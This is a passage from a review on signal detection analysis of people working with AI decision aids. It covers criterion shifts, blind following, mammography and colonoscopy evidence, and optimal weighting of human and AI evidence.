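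The blind follower's criterion seems to move by about the same amount, though this person uses a single criterion throughout. Their d′ also seems to fall by a third, although they discriminate as well as ever on the trials where they look at the case. A person whose discrimination had really dropped to 1.01, and whose criterion had shifted by 0.59, would produce the same rates, so no analysis of yes-or-no answers from this one task could distinguish the two people.

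Comparison with unaided trials helps a little, because a pure criterion shift leaves d′ unchanged. Bartlett and McCarley could not use this check when they compared two main accounts, one in which people shift their criterion and one in which they settle disagreements by deferring to the aid at a fixed rate. They scored each account on a measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity, where lower is better and a difference of 3 to 7 is considerable. The scores were 2375 and 2374, a difference too small to favour either account.

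Bartlett and McCarley tentatively preferred the criterion account because it seemed more plausible. It gave a consistent picture in which people shifted their criteria too little, averaging −0.54 and 0.60 when the optimal values were −1.19 and 1.19. The deferral account fitted best if people's rates of deferring were spread evenly from never to always, which Bartlett and McCarley thought unlikely. This argument is fairly weak, since people may well differ that much in how often they defer to a machine.

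A model can also predict team discrimination well but get the strategy wrong. In the same data, a model in which people defer as often as the aid is right came within 0.11 of the observed team d′, but it missed the observed criteria by about 1.4 in each direction.

Partial following is also easy to overlook when people reject some bad advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an automated system's recommended manoeuvre on 75.3% of trials when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong. The paper takes the difference as a sign that they "were not simply blindly following" the recommendation. The difference rules out blind following on every trial, but the figures would also fit people who followed blindly on 32% of trials and chose for themselves on the rest, with 64% accuracy.

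A second rival explanation is that the person does not respond to the advice. Suppose the same cases are hard for the person and the aid, so that their evidence has a correlation of 0.3 among signal cases and among noise cases. The person has a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral criterion, and never sees the advice. If a researcher sorts this person's answers by what the aid would have advised, c is −0.27 for yes and 0.27 for no, and d′ is 1.15 for both. If the researcher instead sorts them by whether the aid would have been right, d′ is 1.70 when it would have been right and 0.61 when it would have been wrong.

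Strickland and colleagues avoided this problem by making their aid fail on randomly chosen trials. A real AI fails more often on difficult cases, so studies of real systems need a baseline that simulated aids do not require. The aid should also run on the unaided trials, with its advice hidden, so that researchers can compare the answers people give when they see a yes from the aid with those they give when the yes is hidden.

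Even a genuine shift in c does not show whether the person's cut-off or their perception has changed. If a yes from the aid made every bag look a little more suspicious, both evidence distributions would move up by the same amount, and c would fall while d′ stayed the same, even if the person kept the same cut-off. *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, by Witt, Taylor and colleagues, therefore rejects the common inference that a change in bias without a change in d′ leaves perception untouched. An unchanged d′ means only that people separate the two kinds of case as well as before.

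### Confidence ratings and obvious cases

The two accounts predict different ROC curves, which researchers can plot from confidence ratings. If people only shift their criterion, their answers after "yes" advice and after "no" advice fall at different points on the same curve. If they follow the advice blindly, their answers form two curves, neither with the usual shape.

Suppose the person who follows the aid on 40% of trials reports full confidence whenever they do. After a yes from the aid, at least 40% of noise cases will count as yes answers, even at the strictest cut-off on the confidence scale. The d′ calculated from this person's ratings would be about 0.3 at a strict cut-off (c of 1.5 on the trials they judge for themselves), 1.0 at a neutral one and 1.3 at a lenient one (c of −1.5). For someone who only shifts their criterion, d′ would be 1.5 at all three cut-offs.

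This test depends on how people rate their confidence when they follow the aid. If they spread those ratings over the whole scale, the curve changes shape again. Memory researchers have used similar tests for decades to find out whether recognition is graded or all-or-none. *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory* reports that recognition seemed graded when people ranked words and faces by how likely they were to have studied them, but all-or-none in related tasks with confidence judgments.

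Bartlett and McCarley suggest another test, varying the strength of the signal. A person who shifts their criterion will overrule the aid when their own evidence is strong enough, while a blind follower will follow it just as often when the signal is obvious. Someone who blindly follows the aid on 40% of trials can therefore catch at most 60% of the signals it misses, however obvious they are, whereas someone who has only raised their criterion will catch nearly all of the most obvious ones. Including a few unmistakable signals that the aid marks "Safe" would therefore be very informative, although people might stop trusting an aid that makes such obvious errors.

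Tikhomirov and colleagues gave different groups numerical readings that were either easier or harder to classify. They favoured an account in which people sometimes shift their criterion and sometimes defer to the advice. This implies that d′ calculated within each kind of advice will understate how well people discriminate when they do use the readings.

### Response times and evidence accumulation

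Signal detection theory does not model how long a decision takes. Evidence-accumulation models use response times as well as answers, so they can distinguish processes that produce similar patterns of answers. Strickland and colleagues used one such model, the linear ballistic accumulator, which represents a decision as a race. Each possible answer has an accumulator that starts at a random level and rises at a steady rate, and the first to reach its threshold determines the answer. The rates depend on the evidence. The thresholds reflect caution, and a lower threshold for one answer is a bias towards it.

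*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) defines processing quality as the rate at which evidence builds up for the correct answer minus the rate for the wrong one. This is the nearest equivalent of discrimination. The sum of the two rates is urgency, which measures how fast evidence builds up regardless of which answer is correct.

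Advice could affect this race by speeding up the accumulator for the answer it recommends (excitation), slowing down the other one (inhibition), or changing the thresholds. In the air traffic experiment, inhibition was by far the largest effect and excitation was small. The thresholds hardly differed between aided and unaided blocks, and the data did not support a version of the model in which they changed with each recommendation.

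This is consistent with the criterion account, even though the advice altered the rates and the rates represent evidence, because the change depends on what the aid recommends and not on what is true. If inhibition slows the opposing accumulator by an amount I, processing quality rises by I when the advice is right and falls by I when it is wrong. The false d′ values of 2.5 and 0.5 follow the same pattern, and averaging removes it in both cases. In a signal detection analysis, changing the rates by a constant amount would appear mainly as a shift in c. The finding therefore concerns how the bias works and is not evidence that the advice helped people tell conflicts from safe passes.

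The response times are evidence against widespread blind following in this experiment. A person who copies the aid doesn't need to study the aircraft and should answer quickly. But when the aid was right, correct answers took 2.08 seconds, compared with 2.03 seconds on matched unaided trials. When the aid was wrong, correct answers took 2.48 seconds, compared with 2.02, as we would expect if people had to overcome the influence of the wrong advice.

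However, the incentives discouraged copying, because the penalty for accepting a wrong recommendation was nine times the penalty for rejecting a right one. *Automated decision aids* (2023) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time in the same kind of task. People treated the weaker aid mainly as an adviser, but they accumulated evidence directly from the stronger aid's advice. Those who did this more also trusted the stronger aid more. Blind following may therefore be a more plausible alternative explanation when the aid is very accurate.

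Response times can also show a change that the answers don't. In the first experiment of *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), 46 people agreed or disagreed with advice on whether X-rays showed a fracture. The advice supposedly came from an AI in one block and from other participants in another. People agreed equally often with both, but took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI's advice. In the model, higher thresholds accounted for the delay.

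The best-fitting version of that model let the thresholds depend on whether the advice was correct, but people cannot set their caution according to something they have not yet worked out. Strickland and colleagues kept their thresholds the same for conflicts and non-conflicts for this reason. The evidence that responses to AI advice are slower is solid, but the threshold explanation is less secure than the model's fit suggests.

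### Unequal variances and sparse cells

Unequal variances still cause errors in d′ when trials are split by the advice. Suppose that the zROC slope is 0.6, as in baggage screening, and that a person with a dₐ of 1.5 shifts their criterion so that their false alarm rate rises from 11% after "no" advice to 40% after "yes" advice. The ordinary formula gives a d′ of 1.74 after "no" and 1.34 after "yes". This drop could be mistaken for a sign that people look less carefully after a "yes", but dₐ is 1.5 in both cases.

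The slope should come from unaided trials, because blindly following the advice distorts the curve from aided trials. *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) offers a correction that uses response times.

A good aid poses a different problem because it makes few errors. Bartlett and McCarley gave each participant 100 trials with an aid that was right 93% of the time, so it was wrong on about seven. A participant's d′ on trials the aid marked yes depends on the false alarm rate for the noise trials among them, and there would be only three or four of those. With four such noise trials and a true false alarm rate of 40%, one person's d′ has a standard error of about 0.6. Kunar's experiment had 1,000 images per condition, but only 20 contained a cancer and had a prompt in the wrong place.

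Adding the counts of all participants would fill these cells but mix their criteria. Hierarchical estimation avoids this mixing. In the version that Bartlett and McCarley used, each person's d′ and c come from group-level normal distributions. These values determine the person's hit and false alarm rates, which predict their counts. The model estimates the group and the individuals together, so it draws the estimates for people with little data towards the group average and gives those people less influence on the result.

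Their version gave each person separate criteria after a yes and after a no but fixed d′ at its unaided level. That is reasonable for comparing strategies, but a study testing whether discrimination has changed must let d′ vary too. Hierarchical fitting also cannot replace missing data. Strickland and colleagues warn in their 2026 guide that when only a few trials bear on a parameter, it can trade off against others, and the fitting may take much longer to converge.

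### What a study should report

Response counts are the most useful thing a study can publish, provided they are given separately for each participant and each kind of advice, with unaided trials sorted by the advice the aid would have given. Readers can then calculate every measure discussed here. Researchers should also use a hierarchical model to estimate d′ (or dₐ, if the slope differs from 1) and c after "yes" advice and after "no" advice, and report the uncertainty of each estimate. They should report team discrimination too, labeled separately.

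Researchers should compare trials that have the same AI advice, shown in some and hidden in others. If c changes when the advice is shown but d′ does not, a criterion shift is the simplest explanation. If d′ falls, people may be taking in less of the evidence, or they may sometimes be following the advice blindly. Researchers should fit both accounts, and a mixture of the two, to confidence ratings or response times.

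A rise in d′ within each kind of advice would be the most informative result, because neither criterion shifts nor blind following can produce it once the analysis allows for unequal variances. If the aid displays only a yes or a no, the person must have got more information from the case itself.

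## Whether advice changes the evidence people take in

The contingent criterion model assumes that advice changes how much evidence a person requires but not the evidence itself. This assumption could fail in several ways. A mark on a mammogram may draw a radiologist's eyes towards a tumour or away from one. A confident recommendation may lead people to stop looking sooner. Someone who has relied on an AI for months may get worse at the task without it. Unlike a criterion shift, all of these would change the person's own d′.

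### What a mark could do to a search

Suppose a reader answers yes to 10% of healthy mammograms and to 89% of the cancers they look at directly. Without an aid, they look directly at 80% of cancers and treat the other 20% like healthy images, answering yes to 10% of them. Their hit rate is 0.80 × 0.89 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.73, which gives a d′ of 1.90. The table shows what happens if an aid's marks change only where this reader looks.

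| Situation | Cancers the reader looks at | Hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80% | 73% | 1.90 |
| Mark on the cancer | 100% | 89% | 2.50 |
| Mark somewhere else | 50% | 49% | 1.27 |
| No mark, and the reader searches less | 60% | 57% | 1.47 |

The false alarm rate is 10% in every row, so these are changes in discrimination. The reader cannot know in advance which marks are in the right place. If three-quarters of the marks on images with cancer are on the cancer, d′ across all the marked images is 2.09, only a little better than with no aid. In practice, a mark probably also makes the reader more willing to say yes, in which case real data contain both effects.

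### Boxes on mammograms

Kunar pasted tumours into healthy mammograms and trained students to find them. Each participant saw 1,000 images in each condition, and 100 of them had a tumour. Of these 100 images, 60 had a red box around the tumour, 20 had one around healthy tissue, and 20 had no box. Of the 900 healthy images, 225 had a box. Two experiments had 20 participants each.

Participants missed the fewest tumours when the box was on the tumour, more when it was elsewhere, and the most when there was no box. A criterion shift easily explains this result, because any box makes people more willing to say yes. Participants also did not have to say where the tumour was, so a yes prompted by a box on healthy tissue counted as a hit if there was a tumour elsewhere. If a misplaced box only distracted people, they should have missed more tumours with it than with no box.

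The d′ values had a different order, highest with a well-placed box, lower with no box and lowest with a misplaced one. The highest value is hard to interpret because a healthy image cannot have a well-placed box, so the false alarm rate has to come from another kind of image. If it comes from images without a box, the calculation again splits trials by whether the advice was correct, and a criterion shift would inflate d′.

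Comparing misplaced boxes with no box is fairer, because a box on healthy tissue can appear whether or not the image contains a tumour. d′ was lower with misplaced boxes, as we would expect if they drew people's eyes away from tumours. But people may also have said yes to some boxes without searching further. Unequal variances could contribute too. Tumours were harder to see in dense tissue, which probably widened the signal distribution, and with a wider signal distribution d′ falls when people become readier to say yes. Kunar tested the three kinds of image together, which does not establish that the difference between misplaced boxes and no box is reliable.

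The second experiment gives better evidence of attention capture, in which a conspicuous mark draws the eye whether or not the viewer wants it to. In one condition, the boxes appeared together with the image. In the other, participants searched and answered first, then saw any box and answered again. Delaying the boxes should protect the search from misplaced ones but reduce the help from well-placed ones. With the delay, misses fell from 29% to 21% overall, mainly because people missed fewer tumours when the box was elsewhere, while misses with a well-placed box rose from 6% to 11%. False alarms did not differ significantly.

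The changes in d′ were in the same direction but weaker. With delayed boxes, d′ tended to be lower when the box was well placed (p = 0.09) and higher when it was misplaced (also p = 0.09), and these cancelled out in the average. The criterion for images with a misplaced box was clearly lower when the box came late. People took only 0.5 seconds over the second answer, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first, so they probably did not search again. Delaying the boxes may therefore have both protected the first search and given people a second chance to say yes. Each person saw only 20 tumour images with misplaced boxes, which is too few to tell how much each effect contributed.

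When participants in the first experiment could choose whether to see the boxes, they viewed them on only 34% of images. They missed more tumours than with automatic boxes (32% against 26%) but made fewer false alarms (17% against 30%), and d′ did not differ overall. These averages imply a stricter criterion with optional boxes (c = 0.24 against −0.06), but Kunar reports a lower c with optional boxes. Averaging over people and kinds of image can distort c, so the error rates are safer to rely on.

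### Advice without a location

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the box with a text message beside the mammogram, which cannot direct the eyes to a particular spot. The 152 participants each judged 300 images, 30 of which showed a tumour. The message flagged 20 of these and 90 of the 270 healthy images. Some groups read "Cancer Present" and others "Cancer Likely". Some groups saw a message only on flagged images, while others also saw the opposite message on the rest.

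Patterson and Kunar sorted the answers by the content of the message, which avoids the error of sorting by whether the message was right. The criterion was much lower for flagged images than for unflagged ones, and the gap was wider when the wording was definite and when every image came with a message. Overall, d′ did not differ significantly (p = 0.10). The contingent criterion model predicts this pattern, which shows that people can come to depend on an aid without any mark capturing their attention.

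Two results do not fit so neatly. The difference in d′ between flagged and unflagged images varied with the wording and with how often messages appeared. The group that saw "Cancer Likely" only on flagged images also missed more tumours with the message than without it. Neither a sensible criterion shift nor blind following would produce this second result, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain it. Because they had no unaided group, their comparison would also not reveal an equal fall in d′ for flagged and unflagged images, which could have happened if the advice made people search every image less carefully.

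### Processing capacity

If advice helped people take in evidence, they might also process each case faster. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* tested this with students who judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. They had advice that was right 82% of the time, advice that was right 50% of the time, or none. The measure of efficiency was a capacity coefficient,

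C(t) = ln F(t) without advice / ln F(t) with advice

where F(t) is the share of answers that people have given by time t. If 60% of unaided answers and 70% of aided ones arrive within 600 milliseconds, C is 1.43 at that point. A value above 1 means that people process the case more efficiently with advice, and a value below 1 means that the advice slows them down.

The first experiment had 36 participants and presented each level of reliability in its own session. Capacity did not differ significantly from 1 when the advice was right, so right advice did not save people time. It fell below 1 when the advice was wrong and the shape was easy, meaning that the advice slowed people down. The second experiment, with another 36 participants, mixed the reliability levels at random. Capacity was then below 1 whenever the advice was wrong and still no different from 1 when it was right.

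These results come from sorting trials by whether the advice was correct, so they do not show that people saw the shapes less well. Strickland and colleagues found a similar lopsided pattern in their air traffic experiment, where advice mainly slowed the build-up of evidence for the answer it opposed. Correct advice therefore slows only a wrong answer that people would usually have rejected anyway, so correct answers come no sooner, while wrong advice slows the build-up of evidence for the correct answer. The same bias would explain the capacity results.

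The first experiment's exclusions may also have hidden part of the effect. The researchers dropped four people for presumed inattention because they were right less than half the time when the better aid gave wrong advice on difficult shapes. But even the ideal user in the earlier example was right in only 36% of the cases where the aid was wrong.

### Stopping sooner

In most experiments, researchers can't observe how much evidence a person has taken in. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, could count it. Their 126 participants steered a ship around a screen and watched six other ships to find the one that was hunting or shadowing them. They could make between 5 and 35 moves before answering, and each move produced more evidence. After the fifth move, an aid that was right 87% of the time highlighted the most suspicious ship.

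People made 15.85 moves on average with the aid and 20.01 without it. If every move adds an equal amount of independent evidence, d′ grows with the square root of the number of moves, so the d′ from people's own observations is 11% lower with the aid. That loss can be worthwhile. Accuracy with the aid was 75%, about 25 percentage points higher than without it, although people would have reached 87% by accepting every recommendation.

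Patton and colleagues removed the aid for the last two trials. People were then less accurate than in the first unaided trials, despite having had more practice. They made only about 17 moves, so some of the decline may come from a habit of stopping early, which they could drop, rather than from a lost ability to recognise a hostile ship. Two trials per person are too few to separate these explanations.

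Benk and Miller also found signs of reduced effort. Participants who received only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision, while those who explored the evidence with tools and received no recommendation took 48.5 seconds. Discrimination rose between training and test in every group, and rose most among those who explored. Benk and Miller suggest that a recommendation discourages the engagement that helps people improve at a task. But some of the extra 20 seconds went to operating the tools, and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups overall.

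The result for the criterion is firmer. People who got a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their criterion between training and test, while the unaided group and the group that explored without a recommendation did not. The interface thus had a clearer effect on how much evidence people required than on how much they extracted.

Eye movements measure effort more directly than time does. Kunar describes a 2019 study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who knew that marks would come later covered less of the image in their first search than people who had no aid, perhaps because they expected the aid to catch what they missed. This is a possible drawback of delaying marks, although Kunar's own participants missed fewer tumours when marks were delayed. Patterson and Kunar report that people search more thoroughly after being told that an aid is fallible. *Framing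 the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* tested this approach.

### Radiologists and screening programmes

Students searching for pasted tumours may behave differently from radiologists with years of practice and a modern AI. The largest test with real patients is a Swedish trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The hit rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

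These rates correspond to a d′ of 3.03 with AI and 2.81 without. Lowering the criterion alone would have raised the hit rate this much only if the false alarm rate had also risen, from 1.5% of healthy women to about 2.6%, or to 3.6% if the zROC slope is 0.6. The trial's confidence interval for the actual rate was 1.4% to 1.6%. Because the false alarm rates were equal with and without AI, sensitivity was higher with AI whatever the slope.

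The gain may be even larger than these figures indicate. The hit rate counts only cancers that screening found or that doctors diagnosed within about two years afterwards. According to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, but later diagnoses fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so the standard group probably still had some undiscovered cancers when the count ended, which would put its true hit rate below 73.8%. However, some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure this.

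None of this shows that any individual radiologist read a mammogram better. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI not only marked suspicious areas but also sorted the mammograms by risk, so some got one reader and others got two. About 90% got a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The procedure therefore concentrated second readings on the most suspicious cases. Radiologists could also have used a lower criterion for mammograms with a high risk score.

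In reader studies, radiologists follow a fixed procedure and read the same kind of cases with and without AI. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*). *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a similar study. The d′ values in the table come from the published error rates.

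| | Hit rate without / with AI | False alarm rate without / with AI | d′ without / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 radiologists, 150 women | 81.7% / 87.2% | 11.0% / 8.9% | 2.13 / 2.48 |
| Reader study in the European guidance | 83% / 86% | 23% / 21% | 1.69 / 1.89 |
| Swedish trial | 73.8% / 80.5% | 1.5% / 1.5% | 2.81 / 3.03 |

In the study of 12 radiologists, neither error rate changed significantly on its own, but the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97 (p < 0.001). This area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. It takes every criterion into account, so readers cannot raise it just by becoming equally more willing to say yes in every case. In the other reader study, the area rose from 0.87 to 0.89.

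Screening programmes outside Sweden report similar changes. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In Germany, detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 with a stable recall rate. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the patients or the radiologists may have contributed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which only one radiologist read each mammogram, so it tests the individual reader more directly. Detection was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI and 5.01 without it, and recalls did not change significantly.

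Team discrimination clearly rose, but the AI's own information could account for the whole increase. By Meyer and Kuchar's approximation, a radiologist with a d′ of 2.13 and an equally good AI with independent errors could together reach about 2.78 if the radiologist only shifted their criterion ideally in response to the advice. The 12 radiologists reached only 2.48 with the AI.

The radiologists' eye movements are therefore more informative. With AI, they looked directly at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds on the region of the cancer instead of 4.4. Total reading time hardly changed. The AI's marks did not help them reach the cancer sooner, but the extra time looking at it may have given them more evidence about whether it was cancer. In *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers told the RSNA that low scores probably reassured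 the radiologists and high scores prompted a more careful second look.

This shift in attention should help when the AI marks the right region. But a radiologist who looks at less of the breast is more likely to overlook a cancer that the AI missed.

### When the AI misleads experts

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median hit rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Both rates are for the same cancers, which strengthens the comparison. The readers' gaze changed only when the prompts were incorrect, which suggests that the AI's errors affected where they looked.

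Still, hits could have dropped without any loss of evidence. If d′ stayed the same, a criterion 0.83 higher when the AI flagged nothing would produce the same drop. The ideal user in the earlier example raised their criterion by 1.11 when the aid gave a negative result. To tell whether discrimination fell, we would also need the false alarm rate on the healthy images that the AI did not flag.

A study by Dratsch and colleagues, also in Sánchez's review, found larger effects but is less informative about whether advice changes the evidence people take in. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very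 experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Copying alone could explain this difference between cases with right and wrong advice. Suppose all cases were equally hard, and readers copied the suggestion in a fixed share of them and judged the rest themselves. The inexperienced readers would then have copied 60% of the time and been right in 49% of their own judgments, while the very experienced readers would have copied 37% of the time and been right in 72%. On this account, experience made people better at the task and less inclined to copy, and the suggestions never affected what anyone saw in the image.

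### Unaided skill after working with AI

Advice would reduce discrimination most lastingly if it eroded people's skill, and the clearest test of this is to take the aid away. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI draws boxes around possible polyps on live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of finding one were 31% lower in the second period.

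The endoscopists were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the patients who still had an examination without it may have differed from earlier patients. The measure also resembles a hit rate without a corresponding false alarm rate. Endoscopists would find fewer adenomas if they became worse at recognising them, searched less carefully, or required stronger evidence before removing a growth. Counting the harmless growths they removed would help show whether their criterion had changed.

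Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline. They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the patients in whom the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
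|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant rise was among inexperienced endoscopists while they were using AI. Their apparent improvement afterwards almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between endoscopists, because three of those with below-average detection did few examinations in the last phase. So there is little sign that they learned from the AI either. The study has no false alarm rate. The endoscopists also estimated polyp sizes themselves, so someone who overestimates sizes would seem to find more.

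The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a modest loss in detection would fit both. For experienced endoscopists, the Norwegian confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of detection to 12% higher, and the Polish one from 47% lower to 11% lower. The studies also measured different situations, since the Polish endoscopists still used AI in their other examinations and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people stop using AI, which would make it more like a habit of searching less thoroughly than a loss of ability. They also cite a 2022 study by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less while they used such a system.

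Training with AI need not harm later performance. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included six endoscopists, so other differences between the trainees could explain this result.

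### Which mechanism fits which evidence

The evidence that advice shifts people's decision criterion is stronger than the evidence that it changes their discrimination, partly because few studies measure what people look at or how long they search.

| Evidence | Mechanism it best supports | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages beside mammograms (Patterson and Kunar) | Criterion shift | No unaided group |
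| Recommendations in a word task (Benk and Miller) | Criterion shift, possibly with less effort | Few judgments per person |
| Boxes shown early or late (Kunar) | Attention capture together with a criterion shift | Weak changes in d′ |
| Response times for shapes | Bias against the answer the advice opposes | Trials sorted by correctness |
| Moves in the ship task (Patton and colleagues) | Less effort | Only two trials after the aid's removal |
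| Radiologists' eye movements | Attention directed to suspicious regions | The AI's scores also informed their answers |
| Swedish screening trial | Higher team discrimination | The whole procedure changed |
| Colonoscopy without AI | Less thorough searching while AI is in regular use | Conflicting results and no false alarm rates |

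## The best a person and an AI could do together

Team discrimination rose in the Swedish screening trial and in the reader studies, but those results do not show how much of the available evidence the teams used. Judging that requires comparing each team's discrimination with the best it could achieve. This ceiling depends on the person's d′, the AI's d′, how much their evidence overlaps and how much of the AI's evidence reaches the person.

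### Adding two sources of evidence

Suppose the person and the AI each have one piece of evidence about a case, x. Each x is measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between that party's noise and signal distributions, so it averages d′/2 for signals and −d′/2 for noise. The team multiplies each piece by a weight, w, and answers yes if the total is high enough:

total = wH × xH + wA × xA

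The average total for signals is higher than the average for noise by wH × d′H + wA × d′A. If the two pieces vary independently within each kind of case, the standard deviation of the total is √(wH² + wA²). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

team d′ = (wH × d′H + wA × d′A) / √(wH² + wA²)

This is highest when each weight is proportional to that party's d′. The reason is that evidence x from a source with a given d′ has a log likelihood ratio of d′ × x. Likelihood ratios from independent sources multiply, so their logarithms add, and weighting each x by its d′ does exactly this addition. Optimal weighting then gives

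team d′ = √(d′H² + d′A²)

and equal weighting gives

team d′ = (d′H + d′A) / √2

For example, a screener with a d′ of 1.5 finds a bag fairly suspicious (x = 0.6), while the evidence from an AI with a d′ of 2.0 points the other way (x = −0.5). The log likelihood ratios are 0.9 and −1.0, which add up to −0.1, so the optimal answer is "no" if half of all bags are dangerous and both errors are equally bad. Adding the two x values with equal weights gives 0.1, so the answer is "yes". The two methods rarely disagree, though, and over many bags equal weighting reduces this pair's accuracy very little.

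| Person's d′ | AI's d′ | Optimal weighting | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.06 | 1.77 |

In the second row, the AI's evidence should count 1.33 times as much as the person's, but the team does better than the AI alone at any ratio above 0.29. In the last row, equal weighting makes the team worse than the AI alone, and even perfect weighting makes it barely better.

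These figures hold only if the AI reports the strength of its evidence in every case. If it gives only a yes or a no, the maximum sensitivity for the pair with individual sensitivities of 1.5 and 2.0 drops from 2.5 to the 2.27 calculated earlier.

### From listeners to human–AI pairs

In 1964, Pollack and Madans proposed two simpler rules, which combine finished answers instead of evidence. Under the first, the team says yes only if both parties do, and under the second, it says no only if both do. If a person with a d′ of 1.5 and an AI with a d′ of 2.0 both use neutral criteria, either rule gives the team a d′ of 2.19. But the first rule shifts the team's criterion by 0.71 toward no, and the second shifts it as far toward yes. If half the cases are signals, the team is therefore right in 81% of them under either rule, compared with 84% for the AI alone. According to Bartlett and McCarley,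 the aided participants in Pollack and Madans's study had a lower d′ than either rule predicts.

The theory of optimal weighting in groups comes from research on hearing. Auditory scientists had modeled how a listener detects a sound with components in several partly correlated channels, such as different frequencies. Sorkin and Dai (1993) replaced the channels with separate observers in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*. In *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, Sorkin and Dai (1994) defined the ideal group as one that detects signals as well as its members' individual abilities allow.

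Sorkin, Hays and West tested real groups against this ideal in 2001. According to *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012), the groups clearly outperformed their individual members by the amount the theory predicted. However, larger groups improved more slowly than predicted.

Perception researchers use the same mathematics to describe how one brain combines sight and touch, with the brain giving more weight to whichever sense is less noisy at the time. Bahrami and colleagues find the parallel uncomfortable, because people in a group that reached the ceiling would have to share information with each other as accurately as one brain combines its own senses.

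A 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues suggested that people do not manage this. Members of each pair privately chose which of two brief displays contained a patch of higher contrast, then discussed the case if they disagreed. Pairs with similar ability did better than their better member, but pairs with very different abilities did not, and they fell well short of optimal weighting. The results were consistent with equal weighting. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* gives a pair's ability under equal weighting as the sum of the two members' abilities divided by √2. By this formula, a pair does worse than its better member whenever the weaker one has less than about 41% of the better one's ability.

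The proposed explanation is that people share only their confidence, which corresponds to x. Optimal weighting also requires each person's d′, but saying "I'm fairly sure" does not reveal how good the speaker is at the task. *Does interaction matter?* qualifies this account by reporting that a rule based on confidence alone was as accurate as real discussion when two people were about equally reliable, but less accurate when they were not, because people in discussion also considered how credible their partner's confidence was.

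### When the evidence overlaps

The formulas so far assume independent evidence, which is unrealistic, as noted earlier. If the two parties' evidence has a correlation of ρ within each kind of case, the AI's evidence already predicts part of the person's, namely ρ × xA. Subtracting this part leaves a remainder that is independent of the AI's evidence. The signal and noise means of the remainder are d′H − ρ × d′A apart, and its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²). Squared d′ values from independent sources add, so

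ceiling² = d′A² + (d′H − ρ × d′A)² / (1 − ρ²)

The second term is what the person contributes. Rearranging gives a form that treats the two parties alike:

ceiling² = (d′H² + d′A² − 2ρ × d′H × d′A) / (1 − ρ²)

The table applies this to the pair at 1.5 and 2.0. The last column is for a team that weights the evidence as if it were independent.

| Correlation ρ | Ceiling | Best weight on the person's evidence, relative to the AI's | Team d′ if it ignores the correlation |
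|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| 0.3 | 2.21 | 0.58 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 0.40 | 2.06 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.91 |

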